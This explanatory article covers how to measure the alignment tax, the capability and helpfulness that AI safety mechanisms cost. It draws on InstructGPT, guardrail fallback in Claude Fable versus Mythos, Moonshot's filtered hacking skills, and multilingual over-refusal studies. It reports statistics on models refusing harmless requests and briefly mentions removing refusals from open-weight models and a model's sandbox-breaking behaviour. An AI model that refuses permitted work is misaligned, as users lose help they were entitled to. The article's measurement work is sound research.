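# Measuring the alignment tax: which costs of AI safety mechanisms to count, and how

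## What the alignment tax is and why its measurement matters

The alignment tax is the extra cost of making an AI system safe or aligned, compared with a specified system without that work. An aligned system does what its users and developers intend without harming other people. The cost may be lost capability, slower answers, higher computing bills, months of development time, or useful answers that users no longer get. Some researchers call it the "safety tax", a term that *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses as a heading.

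Every figure for the alignment tax comes from comparing a system that has a safety mechanism with a baseline, the same system without the mechanism. A safety mechanism is anything a developer adds to reduce harm, either by training the model or by placing checks around it. What each system in the comparison includes depends on how the developer turns a language model into a product.

### From raw model to product

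Developers first pretrain a language model by giving it an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusting it until it predicts well which token (a word or a piece of one) comes next. A model that predicts text well may still fail to help the person using it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's pretrained model GPT-3 why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and GPT-3 continued the text with a mock interview about enlightenment.

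Developers can begin safety work at this stage by leaving harmful material out of the training text, but the model then learns less. Ouyang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which Ngo and others filtered documents in this way. The resulting models wrote less harmful text but were slightly worse at modelling language.

The next stage is training on human feedback. For InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built from GPT-3, about 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked competing answers. The developers used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the fine-tuned GPT-3 answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and training shifted GPT-3 towards answers that scored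 well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers of newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, often add rewards computed by a simple rule, such as whether a program runs, as Wang and colleagues describe.

The developer spends time on alignment and pays for labelling and computation. The model may also lose some of what it learned in pretraining or pick up unwanted habits. For example, InstructGPT was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, and replied that there were too many unpredictable factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had instructed contractors to reward humility.

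Safety training uses the same tools to teach a model to decline harmful requests. InstructGPT's developers left this training to later work and let the model produce harmful output when a user asked for it. The characteristic cost of safety training is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

A guardrail is a check outside a finished model that screens requests or answers and can block them. It is usually a safety classifier, a model that scores text for harmfulness, and the system flags anything above a set score. The system may refuse a flagged request or send it to a less capable model (known as fallback). The checks take time and computation even on harmless requests, and they will flag some of those requests too.

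### The term and its three parts

Concern about an alignment tax predates the papers that made the term familiar. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, from the AI developer Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote of a "general concern" that alignment might impose a tax on performance. They tested this with a very light intervention, a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. They ran models of different sizes on two sets of Python coding problems, with and without the prompt. The prompt lowered the small models' scores but raised those of the two largest, which had 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly reduced accuracy at every size. Askell, Bai and colleagues cautioned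 that more intensive alignment work might still reduce performance.

A few months later, Ouyang and colleagues used "alignment tax" for the drops in performance that RLHF had caused on some standard benchmarks, and they reversed most of these drops. They argued that the tax matters in practice because developers might not adopt a technique with a high one.

Jan Leike, one of the two leaders of the InstructGPT team, widened the term. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separated three costs:

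- A performance tax is a loss of capability. The baseline scores Z on some capability, the aligned model scores Z′, and Z′ is lower than Z.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computation and pay for human feedback.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the time on the calendar between having a pretrained model and having one that is aligned well enough to release.

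Reducing one of the three taxes can increase another. For instance, a company that hires more labellers to finish sooner raises its development tax and lowers its time-to-deployment tax.

Leike also proposed a way to turn a performance tax into money. Suppose the baseline uses an amount of computation C₀ to reach performance Z, and the aligned model needs C₁ to get back to Z. Then

T = 100 × (C₁ − C₀) / C₀

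is the tax in per cent. If the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one, C₁ is twice C₀ and the tax is 100%. Leike's other example is a model that needs the best of four answers on 10% of tasks, and he puts its tax at 40%. That holds if the four answers come on top of a first attempt. If they replace it, average computation is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the baseline, and the tax is 30%. Even a two-line example needs its baseline spelled out. The conversion also assumes that extra attempts can recover the loss, and a model that refuses a request every time leaves nothing to choose from.

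### When the tax is negative

Alignment work can make a product better, which makes the tax negative. InstructGPT is the standard example. Contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from the same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers also preferred InstructGPT to pretrained models of similar size, because pretrained models are not trained to help and are hard to steer.

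This result is easy to overgeneralize, because the gain came from teaching a model to follow instructions, and InstructGPT was not trained to refuse requests. Leike notes that the preference figures leave out content restrictions and other safety measures, which may impose their own tax. A company could therefore report a negative tax for its whole alignment effort while one guardrail blocked harmless requests from paying customers.

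The sign matters for attempts at a formal definition too. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, observes that researchers mostly use the term informally and measure the tax as a benchmark score before alignment minus the score after. Young's alternative treats safety and each ability as directions in the model's internal representation of text. The tax rate for an ability is the squared cosine of the angle α between the two directions:

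τ = cos² α

When the two directions are at a right angle, the rate is 0, and safety can improve without affecting the ability. The rate is 0.25 at 60 degrees and 1 when both directions lie on one line. It is appealing because a developer could estimate it for each ability before doing any alignment training. But squaring removes the sign, so the rate is 1 whether safety and the ability always rise together or one can rise only as the other falls. The rate is better read as a measure of how strongly the two are linked, and developers still have to test whether the ability improves or declines.

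### Intended and collateral loss

Some capability losses are intentional. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot had noticed that the model was getting better at breaking into software during training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Its aim, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, was to avoid releasing open weights that would extend what AI can do in cyberattacks.

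Moonshot then compared two versions of the model on an internal test built from recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code an attacker chooses. The version trained on the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%.

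Those 9.5 points are an intended loss, a drop in a dangerous ability that the mechanism was built to remove. If anything, they measure how well the mechanism worked, so they should not count toward the alignment tax. Maier finds the effect modest, since a model that solves 81% of such tasks is still a strong attacker. A collateral loss is a loss of harmless usefulness that the mechanism was not meant to remove. If the filtering had also made the model worse at fixing ordinary bugs or writing a payroll program, that loss would count toward the tax.

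Whether it did so is harder to establish. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives the released model 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to the best proprietary models. On the company's own test of long coding projects, it scored 61.2%, against 55.95% for the previous model, Kimi K3. These scores compare the released model with competitors and its predecessor. Finding a collateral loss would require running the same coding tests on the unfiltered version, which scored 90.5% on hacking.

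The line between the two kinds of loss also depends partly on judgement. Moonshot itself argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. A defender who wants to prove that a flaw is real may need the skill that the filtering reduced. Whoever measures the tax has to decide whether that defender's loss was part of the aim, and should state that decision before looking at the scores.

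### What a wrong figure does

Understating the cost of a safety measure causes problems after launch. Customers who care about a lost capability can move to a competitor that didn't adopt the measure, and Leike thinks that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious safety measures that interfered with some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer and were more widely used. Leike points out that this is only a correlation, as the products differed in other ways. A business that runs a guardrail on its own system can switch it off, which is quicker than changing supplier. Either way, the measure no longer provides the protection that justified its cost.

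An overstated cost does harm earlier, at the planning stage, when developers can only act on the tax they expect. An inflated estimate can rule out a mechanism with a low tax before anyone has tried it. Percentages of small amounts are especially misleading. Leike imagines AI systems doing alignment research at a computing cost equal to 1% of the cost of developing the next AI system. A 1,000% tax on that research would bring the total to only 11% of the development cost, which a company might well decide to pay, even though the percentage sounds absurd.

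Most people who publish alignment tax figures have a stake in them. Companies that sell safer models or guardrails gain from a low number. So do researchers with a new method. Ouyang and colleagues, whose employer sold access to its models, called their results good news for RLHF as a low-tax technique. A developer that opposes a safety rule gains from a high number, as does a customer who wants looser restrictions. When researchers propose a way to reduce the tax, they benefit if it looks large before their method is applied. Moonshot had reasons to want both high and low numbers, because a large drop on the hacking test supports its claim to be responsible, while a small drop anywhere else helps to sell the model.

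Competitors' tables deserve the same suspicion. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the launch post for the earlier model, includes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in one comparison, with a note that its results "may include fallback behavior". A weaker model may have done some of the work, so the score may reflect Fable 5's safeguards as well as its ability. A reader who skipped the note would mistake the effect of the safeguards for a lack of ability.

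### Five choices behind a cost figure

Honest analysts can also reach different figures from the same system, because each figure rests on choices of baseline, metric, unit, sample and weighting.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a safety mechanism appears to reduce a model's capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 9.5 points lower on the hacking test than its unfiltered twin, but 47.7 points higher than Kimi K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives K3's score as 33.3%. Only the comparison with the twin isolates the effect of filtering, because K3.1 Pro also had far more training than K3.

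The size of the alignment tax depends on what is measured. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3, so alignment added about 1.6% to the computation. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion operations a second.) Leike's rough guess for the increase in total development cost, which includes people's work, was 5–20%.

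The unit is how the analyst expresses the difference. The drop from 90.5% to 81% can correctly be described as 9.5 percentage points, a 10.5% fall in tasks solved, or a doubling of the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, and these descriptions leave very different impressions.

The sample is the set of tasks or requests in the test. Ouyang and colleagues found that public language benchmarks did not reflect how customers used their models. Small details of the sample also matter. When Askell and colleagues measured a small tax on Lambada, changing the format of the questions moved the scores much more than the alignment prompt did.

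The average loss measured across a sample depends on how much weight each part gets. Ouyang and colleagues sorted their customers' prompts into ten kinds of use. Generating text made up 45.6% of the prompts, and "closed" question answering, where the answer lies in a passage the user supplies, made up 2.6%. Suppose a safety mechanism lowered the score on closed question answering by 10 points and had no effect on the other kinds. The average loss would be 0.26 points if the ten kinds were weighted by use, and 1 point if they were weighted equally. For a firm that uses the model only to answer questions about its own documents, the loss would be the full 10 points.

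## Choosing the baseline: what the safer system is compared with

As a formula, the comparison behind a tax figure is:

cost = performance of the baseline − performance of the safer system

Comparing the safer system with a baseline isolates the cost of the safety mechanism only if the two systems differ in nothing else. A newer model, extra training data or another company's engineering often affects the results more than the mechanism does, and can affect them in the opposite direction. Analysts often have to use substitutes because a baseline that differs only in the mechanism does not exist or is available only inside the company.

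### One score, four baselines

Guardrails are the easiest mechanism to isolate, because a developer can switch them off without changing the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strict cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Mythos runs without some of these safeguards and is open only to approved organisations.

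When Anthropic launched version 5.1 in September 2026, it published scores for both on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reproduces the Claude scores, and the AI company Vellum adds that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, and the apparent cost of its safeguards depends entirely on the system next to it:

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Apparent cost to Fable 5.1 |
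|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 (same model, fewer safeguards) | 60.9% | 5.1 points |
| Opus 5 (another Anthropic model) | 52.3% | −3.5 points |
| Fable 5 (previous version) | 42.0% | −13.8 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (competitor) | 37.3% | −18.5 points |

Only the comparison with Mythos 5.1 estimates a tax. Anthropic's footnote attributes that gap to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The negative figures mostly reflect a better model. GPT-5.6 Sol also has safety mechanisms, so that comparison reflects both companies' taxes. Buyers still need it because they can choose GPT-5.6 Sol but usually can't choose Fable without safeguards.

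Even the comparison with Mythos leaves out any capability lost to safety training, because both versions went through the same training and any such loss affects both scores. The 5.1-point difference therefore measures only the loss from Fable's extra guardrails, which is part of the total loss from making the model safe.

Even with the right baseline, a developer can compare the wrong sessions. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed "effectively the same" as Mythos 5. The second claim is close to true by definition, because the guardrails reduce capability in the other sessions.

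Outside testers had a harder time because they had no access to Mythos 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those that were flagged and passed to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The 5.2-point difference doesn't show how much fallback lowers performance, because the two groups contain different tasks and the flagged ones may have been harder or easier. Measuring that would require Mythos 5's score on the flagged tasks. The article objects that a score without classifiers describes a model the public can't use. That is a good reason to keep such a score out of product rankings, but it is still the right baseline for measuring the tax.

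### Measuring from the last safeguard

Companies often compare a new guardrail with their old one. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. This comparison is useful to existing customers because it measures improvement, but it doesn't measure what share of requests is still blocked. A 55% fall could take that share from 10% to 4.5% or from 1% to 0.45%.

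Using a poor predecessor as the baseline also makes progress look greater. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after suspending access, it warned that a new classifier would flag harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging. A later classifier would look like a larger improvement when compared with that one than with the launch version.

A similar problem arises with safety training. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) tests a safety training method on chat models that their makers had already trained. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 3.67 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and gained 14.26 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. These figures cover only the added training, because any loss from the makers' training is already in the baseline.

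### Baselines for safety training

Nobody can switch off safety training in a finished model the way they can switch off a guardrail. If the baseline is the raw pretrained model, the obvious alternative, the difference includes the effects of everything the developer did after pretraining. The gain from teaching the model to follow instructions, which gave InstructGPT its negative tax, can then hide any loss from teaching it to refuse. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike guesses that most customers would prefer InstructGPT even if OpenAI spent a lot of extra computation on the pretrained model's answers.

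A model trained only to be helpful is a much better baseline. It follows instructions but has seen no safety examples, so the comparison measures little besides the effect of safety training. Developers rarely release such models, and those that exist may not be free of safety training, since developers typically build them as tools for testing attacks. An outsider who trains one from scratch can't copy the developer's unpublished training method, so the measured alignment tax also includes the effect of every difference between the two methods.

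Researchers can also create a baseline by removing a finished open-weight model's tendency to refuse. This needs no new training data and, in principle, keeps the model's knowledge and its ability to follow instructions. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) used this baseline to test whether the alignment tax is the same for users of every language.

### A paired test in six languages

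Yoon and colleagues compared the released version of each model ("aligned") with a version whose refusals had been removed ("unaligned"). They tested Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, Google's Gemma-3-27B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B. Because each model serves as its own baseline, a general weakness in a language such as Thai would affect both versions.

Yoon and colleagues needed prompts that engage the safety training but still deserve a helpful answer, which ruled out harmful requests and most ordinary tasks. They therefore used three over-refusal test sets (XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard), whose harmless prompts look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. They drew 100 prompts from each set and had GPT-4o translate them from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. This gave 1,800 evaluation instances (300 prompts in six languages) and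 7,200 comparisons across four models.

Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which of the two answers was more useful and had instructions not to reward refusals. It saw each pair twice, with the order reversed, to cancel any preference for the first or second position. For a language L, the cost is the probability that the judge prefers the unaligned answer:

Cost(L) = P(unaligned answer preferred | L)

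The marginal cost is the extra cost relative to English:

Marginal cost(L) = Cost(L) − Cost(English)

To check the judge, Yoon and colleagues asked one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese to compare about 100 pairs each. The speakers agreed with the judge on 77% of 292 verdicts, and only 20 of the 67 disagreements reversed the winner. A second AI judge, GPT-5.2, gave average win rates within 2.5 percentage points of the first judge's in the four languages tested. This is decent evidence, but it rests on one person per language and covers half the languages. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that raw AI verdicts can rank models differently from human votes, and that a small set of human labels is enough to correct the bias. Yoon and colleagues did not use their human labels to correct the win rates.

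### What zero cost looks like

The formula can mislead because, read literally, it counts a tie as no cost. If two identical models tied on 40% of prompts and each won half of the rest, the measured cost would be 30%, although neither was better.

Yoon and colleagues' appendix suggests a different treatment. They convert five-point verdicts into scores with the method of Arena-Hard, a benchmark from *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). Li, Chiang and colleagues designed it to penalise large losses more heavily. An early version of this scoring, in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), gives 10 points for a win, 5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Yoon and colleagues also treat the aligned model's win rate as 1 minus the cost, which is consistent with counting a tie as half a win for each side.

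On that reading, 50% means no difference. A reported cost of zero would mean that the aligned model won every comparison, which is an enormous benefit. Ignoring the extra weight on large wins, a more natural scale is

net cost = 2 × Cost − 1

which is 0 when neither model is better and negative when the aligned one is.

The zero point remains somewhat uncertain. Gemma's English cost on OR-Bench is 7.5%, so if each tie counts as half, at most 15% of verdicts can be ties. But in the human check, the judge or the native speaker called a tie on 41 of 98 English pairs, compared with 24 of 98 Korean pairs. If ties were actually counted as no cost, the English cost would look lower partly because English had more ties.

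### Who pays more

Averaged over the three test sets, the costs were as follows, with Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning switched off:

| Language | Llama-3.3 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma-3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.1% | 28.4% | 17.5% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 44.1% | 34.0% | 33.6% | 55.6% |
| Vietnamese | 51.9% | 40.0% | 37.6% | 47.0% |
| Arabic | 54.7% | 41.4% | 36.9% | 44.1% |
| Korean | 53.9% | 40.6% | 37.6% | 43.8% |
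| Thai | 48.9% | 40.9% | 38.6% | 45.0% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that costs are consistently higher for users of other languages than for English users, but "consistently" is too strong because the pattern is clear in only two of the four models. For Gemma and Qwen2.5, costs are higher than in English in all five languages, with average marginal costs of 19.3 and 10.9 points. For Llama, the average is only 0.6 points, and costs are lower in Chinese and Thai than in English. For Qwen3, the average is −10.3 points, and English users have the highest cost.

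Whether a result counts as a cost also depends on the zero point. Across Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma, 43 of the 54 combinations of model, language and test set are below 50%. If 50% is the zero point, the judge usually found the safety-trained model more helpful, even on prompts chosen to provoke refusals. Gemma's Thai users then got a smaller benefit than its English users, which is still unequal treatment but not a loss compared with the unaligned model.

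### Worse answers without a refusal

Refusals explain most of the inequality between languages on OR-Bench-Hard, but not on XSTest. On OR-Bench-Hard, the aligned Gemma refused 22% of prompts in English and 53% in Vietnamese, and its cost was 24% and 54% respectively. On XSTest, the aligned Qwen2.5 refused 9% of prompts in both English and Korean, and the unaligned version refused 7% and 8%, yet the cost was 34.5% in English and 52% in Korean. Most of that 17.5-point gap must come from the quality of the answers, so counting only refusals would have missed it.

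In one example, both versions of Qwen2.5 gave a sensible checklist for testing security cameras. The aligned version listed 10 steps and the unaligned version listed 14, including alarm integration and keeping a record of the results. The judge slightly preferred the longer list.

Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the judge's reasons in cases where both versions complied. The most common reasons were practical detail and breadth of coverage. Yoon and colleagues infer that safety training suppresses depth and factual precision. But the labels explain whichever answer won, and the aligned answer often won, so they reflect the judge's criteria more than what safety training removed. Answer length also accounts for some of the effect. When Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, Gemma's average marginal cost fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points and Qwen2.5's from 10.9 to 8.0.

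### Did removing refusals damage the baseline?

Removing refusals may make a model worse in general, and comparing the safer system with a damaged baseline makes the alignment tax look smaller than it is. Yoon and colleagues report that Gemma's average score on five multilingual tests fell from 66.0 to 62.2 after refusals were removed, and Qwen3's fell from 69.2 to 65.5, while Llama and Qwen2.5 lost less than a point. The aligned Gemma therefore had an advantage unrelated to safety, and its measured tax is probably too low.

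Yoon and colleagues reply that languages can still be compared if the damage is about equal in each, because it then largely cancels out of the marginal cost. They took the gap between the aligned and unaligned versions on harmless benchmark tasks in each language and subtracted the same gap in English. The average absolute difference ranged from 0.56 points (Llama) to 1.93 points (Qwen2.5). This supports their comparison between languages but not their estimates of how large the costs are.

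Qwen2.5's imbalance would also make the cost in English look lower than it is, because its unaligned version trailed by 2.5 points in English and by at most 1.4 in the other five languages. In a control test on 300 everyday instructions that should not engage safety training, however, Qwen2.5's average marginal cost disappeared (−0.1 points), so the imbalance probably had little effect on the results. Gemma's marginal cost fell from 19.3 to 6.2 points, which suggests that about a third of its gap has some cause other than a reaction to sensitive prompts.

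Yoon and colleagues also built a baseline that didn't require removing refusals from a model. They trained two copies of the pretrained Qwen3-8B on 60,000 instruction examples in six languages. One copy also got 20,000 more instruction examples, and the other got 20,000 English safety examples. The alignment tax was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. They left out Korean because the small models wrote it poorly. When they had removed refusals from the released Qwen3-32B, the corresponding figures were 57.4% and 47.9%. Chinese differed most, at 41.5% in the retrained pair and 55.6% in the released model, which they attributed to Alibaba's intensive alignment work in Chinese.

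The agreement is good evidence that removal did not create Qwen3's pattern. But in that pattern the alignment tax is highest for English users, so the retraining does not confirm the main finding, which comes from Gemma and Qwen2.5. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The two copies also differ in how much ordinary data they were trained on, because the safety examples replaced 20,000 ordinary ones.

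### Reading cost beside safety gained

A safety mechanism that never engages blocks no useful answers, but it also protects nobody. Any estimate of the alignment tax therefore needs a second figure, measured against the same baseline, for the harm the mechanism prevented. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that studies of the alignment tax measure different aspects of the trade-off, and concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together. For example, Fable 5.2's 55% reduction in blocks is an improvement only if the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, as Anthropic claims.

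Yoon and colleagues define the safety gain as the unaligned model's rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts minus the aligned model's rate. In Chinese, Gemma's safety training achieved almost the same gain as in English (77.5 points against 78.4) at nearly twice the cost. In Arabic, Llama's users got a smaller gain than in English (18.4 points against 22.5) at a higher cost (54.7% against 50.1%), which Yoon and colleagues call a double penalty.

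The paper attributes Qwen3's low costs outside English to a safety mechanism that fails to engage there. This can happen, but the paper's results support it only modestly. Qwen3's safety gain was 72 points in English and between 65 and 72 in the other languages, so the mechanism was working in all of them. Korean fits the explanation best because it had both the smallest safety gain and the lowest cost.

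The safety figures are also a check on the baseline. With refusals removed, Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to between 66% and 84% of the harmful English prompts. Llama did so for only 30%, which suggests that much of its safety training survived. Its measured tax of about 50% in English may therefore mean that the two versions were too alike to reveal the true tax.

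## Measuring lost capability

The usual measure of lost capability is the drop in a benchmark score after safety work. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on making reasoning models safer, uses this measure but counts a gain as zero. If J₀ is the reasoning score before safety training and J₁ the score after it, then

safety tax = J₀ − J₁ if J₁ is lower than J₀, and 0 otherwise

Counting gains as zero biases the average tax upward. Suppose safety training has no real effect, and chance moves the scores on ten tests by two points each, five up and five down. The average change is zero, but the average tax under this definition is one point. Recording gains as negative taxes avoids this bias.

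The choice of test is a bigger problem, because a difference in scores covers only the abilities in the test.

### What InstructGPT lost and recovered

Ouyang and colleagues ran a set of public language benchmarks on GPT-3, on a version of InstructGPT trained with RLHF alone, and on a version that included a remedy for the losses. These are some of the scores of the largest models when the prompt contained a few worked examples:

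| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

RLHF alone lowered scores by about 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation, but raised the score on RTE. Continuing to train the model on ordinary pretraining text during RLHF, to preserve its existing abilities, recovered most of the losses and barely changed how much the contractors liked the answers. This doubled training time, so it reduced the loss of capability by using more computation. A simpler remedy, penalising the model for drifting from its starting point, failed on the smallest model even at 100 times the usual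 strength.

The remaining loss depends on whether the prompt includes worked examples. On DROP, the remedied model trailed GPT-3 by 1.9 points with them and by 12.3 points without them (15.2 against 27.5). Most of the larger gap appeared before RLHF, since the model trained only on contractors' sample answers scored 15.8.

Some of the gap may come from a change in style. DROP is scored by F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match a reference. For a question about the second largest age group in a city, the reference is "25 to 44". A model that replies "The second largest age group was 25 to 44" is right, but only three of its nine words match, so its F1 is 0.5. Worked examples show the model that answers should be short. A researcher who tests only without examples may record a loss of reading ability when the model has just started to write full sentences.

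### Averaging the old and new weights

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked capability losses during RLHF training. Their baseline was OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, after they had trained it to follow instructions. This separates the effect of RLHF from that of instruction training. As RLHF proceeded and the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while scores on common-sense question answering first improved and then declined. A developer who stopped early could therefore have reported a negative tax on common sense and a positive one on translation for the same model.

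Lin and colleagues then compared ways to limit the damage, including stopping early, penalising large changes to the weights (the model's parameters) and training only a small set of added weights. All of them preserved more of the old abilities, and all of them gave up some reward. The best compromise was almost always the simplest method, which averages the weights from before and after RLHF:

averaged weights = (1 − a) × old weights + a × new weights

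Here a is a number between 0 and 1. Lin and colleagues recommend 0.2, which by this formula keeps the model much closer to the old weights than to the new ones. They also tried replaying pretraining text, as OpenAI had done. They used up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, but averaging still did better on two of three benchmarks, and it requires no further training.

A refined version uses different values of a for different layers of the model. It raised the reading comprehension score of Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model, from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The model's answers also won slightly more comparisons against GPT-4's. These gains are relative to the aligned model, and calculating what share of the lost capability was recovered would require the scores from before alignment. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces the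 tax without eliminating it.

### Reasoning models and the "safety tax"

The largest losses are in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three reasoning models, all built from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They used two datasets, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. Every response in DirectRefusal is a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length before it responds.

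They measured harm as the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer. For reasoning they used GPQA, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science:

| Model and safety data | GPQA before | GPQA after | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1, DirectRefusal | 58.6 | 35.4 | 60.4 | 0.8 |
| s1.1, SafeChain | 58.6 | 51.5 | 60.4 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, DirectRefusal | 55.6 | 40.4 | 50.7 | 6.3 |
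| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, SafeChain | 55.6 | 54.6 | 50.7 | 42.1 |
| LIMO, DirectRefusal | 49.5 | 34.9 | 29.5 | 1.2 |
| LIMO, SafeChain | 49.5 | 41.4 | 29.5 | 30.5 |

Huang and colleagues also gave s1.1 two mathematics tests, AIME24 and MATH500. Its average score across all three tests fell by 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 with SafeChain. DirectRefusal left the model at 32.5%, below the 40.8% of the Qwen model it was built from, so safety training had erased the entire gain from reasoning training. The Qwen model had also been fairly safe, with a harm score of 16.7%, so reasoning training had introduced much of the harm that safety training later removed.

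Two rows of Huang and colleagues' table poorly fit the apparently unavoidable trade-off they describe. Training on SafeChain lowered LIMO's capability score by 8 points without making it safer. DeepSeek's model lost only 1 point, but its harm score also fell by only 8.6 points. Huang and colleagues suspect the capability loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain responses, so the training text resembled what the model already produced.

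These figures are better evidence of how much capability crude safety training can remove than of how much safety training usually removes. The training used only harmful questions, repeated five times, and DirectRefusal also gave the model 1,000 examples of very brief thinking, which alone could plausibly ruin its mathematics. Huang and colleagues call their procedure simplified, and they quote DeepSeek's description of a final training stage that works on helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. Brevity may not fully explain the loss, though. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a different group found in 2025 that safety data with shorter reasoning gave the better trade-off.

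### Methods that shrink the loss

Later work suggests that much of the tax depends on how developers train for safety. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, restrict safety training to changes that leave ordinary tasks alone. They run 1,000 ordinary prompts through the model and record the signals K that enter each layer. A layer with weights W turns these into WK. Safety training changes the weights by some amount Δ, and the method allows only changes for which ΔK = 0. Then

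(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

and the layer treats the ordinary prompts exactly as before. The permitted changes form what mathematicians call the null space of K. In practice few directions are completely unused, so Niu and colleagues also permit changes in directions that the ordinary prompts hardly use, and the protection is approximate.

The paper tested two models on seven abilities. The average score rose by 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and fell by 0.6 points for Llama3-8B. The share of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 13.8% to 0.5% for Qwen and from 7.5% to 0.2% for Llama. The paper puts the largest capability loss at 2.67%, but its own results include a drop of 2.9 points for Llama on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following.

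Other safety methods did far worse on the same model. In Niu and colleagues' runs, W-DOOR cut Qwen's score on the mathematics test MATH from 74.8% to 37.2%, and SafeRLHF cut its AlpacaEval score from 94.4% to 57.0%. Niu and colleagues had an interest in rival methods doing badly, but that alone is unlikely to explain differences this large. A single figure for a model's alignment tax therefore makes little sense without the name of the safety method used.

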